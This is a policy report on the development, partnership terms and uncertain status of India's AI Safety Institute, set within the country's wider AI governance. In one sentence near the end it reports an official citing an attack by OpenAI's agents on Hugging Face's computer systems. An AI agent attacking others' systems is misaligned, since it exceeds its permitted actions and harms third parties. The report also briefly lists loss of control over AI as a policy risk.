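IndiaAI had good reason to want partners to share the cost. At ₹1 crore each, ten partners would use about half of the pillar's five-year budget in one year, and the same budget had to cover the research projects. Requiring a large contribution also discourages organisations that only want to advertise a connection with the Institute.

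The posting to MeitY would save money too. With ten partners, the ministry would have ten technical people in New Delhi without having to recruit them, which would help the hub have enough staff to coordinate everyone else. However, they would still be employees of the partners, so someone on an AI startup's payroll could end up working inside the ministry that makes AI policy.

### Which institutions the terms favour

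These conditions suit the large public technical institutes best. An IIT already has laboratories, publications and professors with long careers in AI. Institutes in Delhi would find the conditions easiest to meet, because their employees could work at MeitY without moving house. Universities and technical institutes also took part in 11 of the 13 winning projects in the project rounds.

In May 2025, the ten-year rule required a leader who had entered the field by 2015, several years before today's chatbots existed. Many specialists in the safety of large language models started later. The rule would reliably select experienced managers, but it might exclude some of the people who know most about the newest systems.

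Small non-profits would struggle most with the cost, because their donors have often decided in advance how the money must be spent. Groups like CivicDataLab and Digital Futures Lab, which both won project grants, are the most likely to know how AI affects people on welfare or in villages. They could get round the funding problem by applying jointly with an IIT, which would supply the laboratory and the senior leader while the non-profit supplied the fieldwork. But the IIT would then be the stronger partner, and the non-profit might have little say when the Institute changed the assignment.

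The ownership rule excludes the Indian subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusion is a little strange, since the company had agreed with IndiaAI in January to support the creation of the Institute. The rule would also exclude an Indian startup if foreign investors held most of its shares, or if it had moved its parent company abroad to raise money. But the rule makes the Institute less dependent on the foreign companies whose models it would presumably want to test.

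Indian companies also have conflicts of interest. Kumar promotes partnership to startups as a chance to help shape the rules they will later have to follow. Companies know things about AI systems that universities don't, which is a reason to include them. But a company that sells chatbots should not design the benchmark that ranks them, and none of the reported conditions would prevent it from doing so. The Institute could avoid the worst conflicts by assigning such companies to other work.

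### Partnerships compared with project grants

IndiaAI's stress-testing call of October 2025 is the most useful comparison, because it came from the same pillar and its full terms are public.

| | Standing partnership | Stress-testing grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the work | The Institute, which can change it | The applicant, within a set theme |
| Duration | Not announced | One year |
| IndiaAI's money | Amount not announced; reportedly at most half the cost | Up to ₹1 crore |
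| Recipient's share of the cost | Reportedly at least half | None specified |
| Required team | Reportedly a senior leader and three technical staff | No minimum size |
| Number of applications | One per organisation | Several, if each project is distinct |
| Hardware purchases | Reportedly not allowed | Not allowed |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Reportedly excluded | Excluded |

The grant looks like the better deal for the organisation, because a grantee can propose something it already wants to build and does not have to match the government's money. A partner gets a longer relationship, some influence and perhaps prestige.

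For the government, the main advantage of a partnership is speed. Both project rounds took about ten months from opening the call to announcing the winners, and AI companies may release several new generations of models in that time. Once partner cells were working, the Institute could ask one to examine a new model the week it came out. Cells could also keep tools such as deepfake detectors up to date, which a one-year grant does not pay for.

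However, partnerships are harder to hold to account. IndiaAI requires applicants for stress-testing work to define measurable milestones, and grantees must report on progress at least every six months and submit audited accounts each year. IndiaAI also told prospective partners to follow its grant-in-aid terms, so they may face similar audits. But milestones are of limited use when a cell's work keeps changing, because a cell that has achieved little can reasonably attribute this to its latest reassignment.

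Some of the other terms for project grants would be more awkward for a standing partner. Grantees need IndiaAI's approval before they work with foreign collaborators on the project. That is a minor nuisance for a team building one tool, but it could slow down a cell that wanted to run joint tests with the British or Singaporean institutes. Grantees must also return unspent money, so a cell that had set funds aside for an urgent assignment might lose them unless IndiaAI wrote different rules for partners.

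## What has the Institute done since its launch?

The Institute has produced little public work. IndiaAI closed the call for partnerships in July 2025, and since then no list of partners, test of an AI model or research paper from the Institute has been found. As of October 2026, the government had not yet formally established it. In the meantime, IndiaAI funded research projects, a working group held safety discussions ahead of the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and the government created two groups to coordinate and advise on AI policy.

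### The Institute's changing status

IndiaAI described the Institute as established in May 2025, and the government later told Parliament the same. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, about India's AI plans on 30 July, according to LatestLY's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026* appears to cover the same reply, and reports that India "has established" the Institute to coordinate work on responsible AI.

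Three descriptions from 2026 are harder to reconcile. The first is in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a background document on national policy, and the second is in New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. The third is from Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, who spoke at a conference in New Delhi. Business Standard reported his talk in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

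| Date | Who described it | Status of the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | MeitY | "will be set up" |
| 9 May 2025 | IndiaAI | "has been established" |
| 30 July 2025 | Vaishnaw, to the Lok Sabha | India "has established" it |
| 15 February 2026 | Press Information Bureau | One of several new institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing |
| March 2026 | New India Samachar | "is working to build" safety, security and trust |
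| July 2026 | The news agency ANI | "being established" |
| 7 October 2026 | Shrivastava, as paraphrased by Business Standard | Awaiting "formal constitution" |

No official has explained how the Institute could be established in May 2025 and still not be formally constituted 17 months later. The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the Institute is a programme run by IndiaAI staff and not a separate legal body. "Established" would then mean that the programme had begun, and "formal constitution" would mean an order giving it a structure, members and perhaps a head.

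The call for partnerships fits this reading. Applicants had to follow IndiaAI's grant terms, and IndiaAI gave a MeitY mailbox as the contact address. The mailbox's name suggests that it belonged to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. An institute with its own office would probably have had its own contact address.

Some of the contradictions may also come from officials reusing old text. In March 2026, New India Samachar counted only eight projects and described the second-round topics as still under evaluation, five months after IndiaAI announced the five winners. The Press Information Bureau's February document contradicts itself. Its summary lists the Institute among the bodies to establish, but a later table recommends giving it adequate resources, as though it already existed.

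So one sentence in an official document is weak evidence about the Institute. Shrivastava's remark is stronger evidence than the others because he helps run the Mission, spoke recently and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

An institute can work without being a separate legal body. The American and British institutes also sat inside larger government bodies, but both had named leaders and technical staff. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model will want to know who would test it and who would be responsible if it leaked. For the Indian institute, neither is clear from public information.

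### What became of the partners

No list of selected partners has turned up in Press Information Bureau releases or replies to Parliament. IndiaAI could have selected partners without announcing them, but it publicised the winners of both project rounds about ten months after opening each call. By December 2026, 19 months had passed since it opened the call for partnerships.

IndiaAI may be waiting for the government to formally constitute the Institute before setting up partner cells, as it would be awkward to create the cells first. Shrivastava's plans are consistent with this. He said that the Mission intended to add to its 13 research projects once the Institute was formally constituted, although he was not speaking of partner cells.

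The wait is a problem for applicants, because a university that set aside money and engineers for a cell in mid-2025 may well have found other uses for them by now.

It is also unclear whether the existing projects count as the Institute's work. The Morung Express' account of the July 2025 reply links them to the Institute, but in February 2026 the Press Information Bureau credited them to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The Bureau's attribution is better supported, since IndiaAI chose the first eight projects before Vaishnaw announced the Institute.

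### The Institute's place in the governance guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which a MeitY committee drafted after July 2025, give the clearest account of the Institute's intended job. They set out an action plan and seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), Prasada told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines rely on existing laws and introduce no new statutory mechanisms such as audits or oversight bodies.

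The committee divided the central work among three bodies:

- **The AI Governance Group** coordinates policy across the government.
- **The Technology and Policy Expert Committee** advises the Governance Group.
- **The Institute** does research and drafts standards, along with the metrics, testing methods and benchmarks needed to apply them. It works with standards bodies in India and abroad, and gives technical guidance to regulators and industry.

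This largely answers the question Derek O'Brien asked the government in December 2024 about whether the Institute would advise or regulate. It would advise, and the standards it drafted would be for others to adopt.

In a hypothetical case, officials worry that the AI systems banks use to approve loans are unfair to applicants from certain castes. The Institute works out how to test for this and drafts a standard. The expert committee advises on whether existing law covers the problem, and the Governance Group gets the ministries concerned to agree on a position. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, then decides whether to require banks to run the test. Without the Institute's work, the other three bodies could still agree that loan decisions should be fair, but they would have no common way to check.

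The government created the other two bodies in April 2026 and renamed the first the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists members including the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the top civil servants of several departments. None of the listed members represents the Institute. Individual regulators remain responsible for their own fields, according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*.

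MeitY announced the expert committee on 13 April, with professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar among its members, according to Tech Observer. The committee's job includes tracking AI developments abroad and finding gaps in regulation. It also advises on India's position in international forums, as News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports.

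That overlaps with the technical guidance the Institute would give regulators. A committee of professors and industry representatives can judge test results well, but it needs others to produce them. Until the Institute does, the committee will depend on results from companies, universities and foreign institutes.

The action plan shows little urgency about this. Its short-term tasks include setting up key institutions "such as" the Governance Group and the expert committee, but it does not name the Institute. Perhaps the drafters thought the Institute already existed and only needed money. Yet several of their other tasks, including an Indian framework for assessing AI risks and common standards for fairness, cybersecurity and content authentication, depend on the kind of technical work they assigned to the Institute.

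The recommendation of "adequate resources" does not include an amount. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, published by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology on 30 March 2026, gives the Mission's budget again. The small allocation for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had not changed since before the Institute's launch. MeitY told the committee that the purpose of the proposed institute was to "rigorously assess AI models". If this meant the largest models, the work would be expensive for such a budget.

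The guidelines also cover more dangers than the research projects do. The drafting committee's list of risks includes cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. To reduce the risk of losing control, the committee recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. Regulators writing such a rule would need advice on which systems are likely to escape oversight and how to identify them, but none of the 13 projects is designed to provide that advice.

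### The AI Impact Summit and foreign institutes

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, continuing the series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, and Yoichi Iida was its Japanese co-chair.

The working group and IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) organised a one-day conclave in Chennai on 11 December 2025. CeRAI's draft programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists the panellists as still to be decided, so it is good evidence of what the organisers wanted to discuss but not of who attended.

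Their main proposal was an "AI Safety Commons", an open collection of datasets, benchmarks, tools and advice with a focus on poorer countries. Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, was to give the keynote on it. A shared collection is attractive because few of these countries can afford to build every test themselves. Kenya's health ministry, for instance, could take an Indian test for medical chatbots, ask local doctors to replace the questions that only make sense in India, and translate the rest into Swahili.

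Building such a collection would also be an obvious job for the Institute, whose mandate includes tools and benchmarks. But the draft programme for this official Indian event on AI safety does not identify who would host the commons, and it lists no speaker under the Institute's name. An IndiaAI employee was to moderate one panel. The provisional speakers included Patrick Keane of Britain's AI Security Institute, along with people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Infosys and several Indian universities.

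Keane's provisional listing is the closest thing to documented contact with another country's institute, but it concerns a meeting that the Indian institute did not organise. No joint test or formal agreement with a foreign institute has come to light. SuperKalam (2026), an exam-preparation site summarising an official release, reports that the summit produced commitments on frontier AI and a guidance note on governance, but neither is evidence of work by the Institute.

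In his October talk, Shrivastava argued that India and other countries should help decide AI safety rules, rather than leave them to China and the United States. Those two governments had agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold further talks in November.

India's size and its many AI users are good reasons to include it, but its negotiators would have a stronger position if they had their own evidence, such as tests showing that a model's safeguards fail in Marathi. A working institute could supply this fairly cheaply, even without access to unreleased models.

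### The criticism of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, 20 months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece that treated India as having no such institute. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) defines these institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. It warns that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

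The headline is fair by that definition, because the Institute has published no tests and no work on measurement. The warning is a little less convincing, because Indian universities and non-profits already study how AI treats Indian languages and social groups, and they can continue without an institute. But they can't easily speak for the government or get access to a company's unreleased model.

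There is no sign of a direct reply from the government. Shrivastava came closest six days later, when he conceded much of the point by speaking of the Institute's formal constitution as still to come.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, made a more specific complaint, which Business Standard reported alongside Shrivastava's remarks. He said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", and that no models use benchmarks developed independently in India. His institute is one of the programme's main beneficiaries, having won or shared two of the 13 projects.

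Vatsa's first claim is too strong if safety includes bias, as it does throughout the IndiaAI programme. In 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, a benchmark in English and Hindi that measures language models' prejudice about caste, religion, gender and other characteristics. They built part of it by filtering and translating an American dataset, so Vatsa might not count it as independent. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are also working on their benchmark for gender bias in agriculture. The claim is much more plausible if Vatsa meant tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

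The second claim is about adoption, which may matter more, since a benchmark does little good if developers never run it. The government has leverage that academics lack because it subsidises computing power for Indian companies building large models. In return, it could require them to publish their scores on Indian safety benchmarks. This would cost very little and give researchers a reason to build better benchmarks.

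Business Standard does not report a reply from Shrivastava to Vatsa. Shrivastava said that AI changes "on a week-to-week basis", and that this had made innovation a prime focus of the Mission. He also called for proper regulation and guardrails, citing Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

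### The delayed consultation paper

The government's view of regulation changed during 2026. In December 2025, Prasada had told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law at that stage. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that by late April, officials expected the AIGEG to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India. One official said these companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

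In July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, called for a "well-calibrated set of rules" (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He said that even the United States, once the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, had begun to regulate access to some frontier models.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The New Indian Express reported that he called safety the most important point and said the paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. He said industry would have to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes'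 *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

Vaishnaw did not list the Institute among his topics, so its part in the new framework, if any, is unknown. A techno-legal framework would give it plenty to do. If a new rule required large platforms to detect most deepfakes, for example, someone would have to choose the fakes for the test, update them as forgers changed their methods, and check the platforms' claims. If industry has the primary responsibility for safety, the platforms might do this themselves, but they would be tempted to choose easy tests. The Institute would be a natural alternative, but it would need staff and probably a legal right to the platforms' data, which the current guidelines do not give it.

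The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay and connected it with global concerns about AI and encryption. MeitY's reason could justify a delay at almost any time, because advanced models will keep developing, though it is understandable not to want to publish rules that are already out of date.
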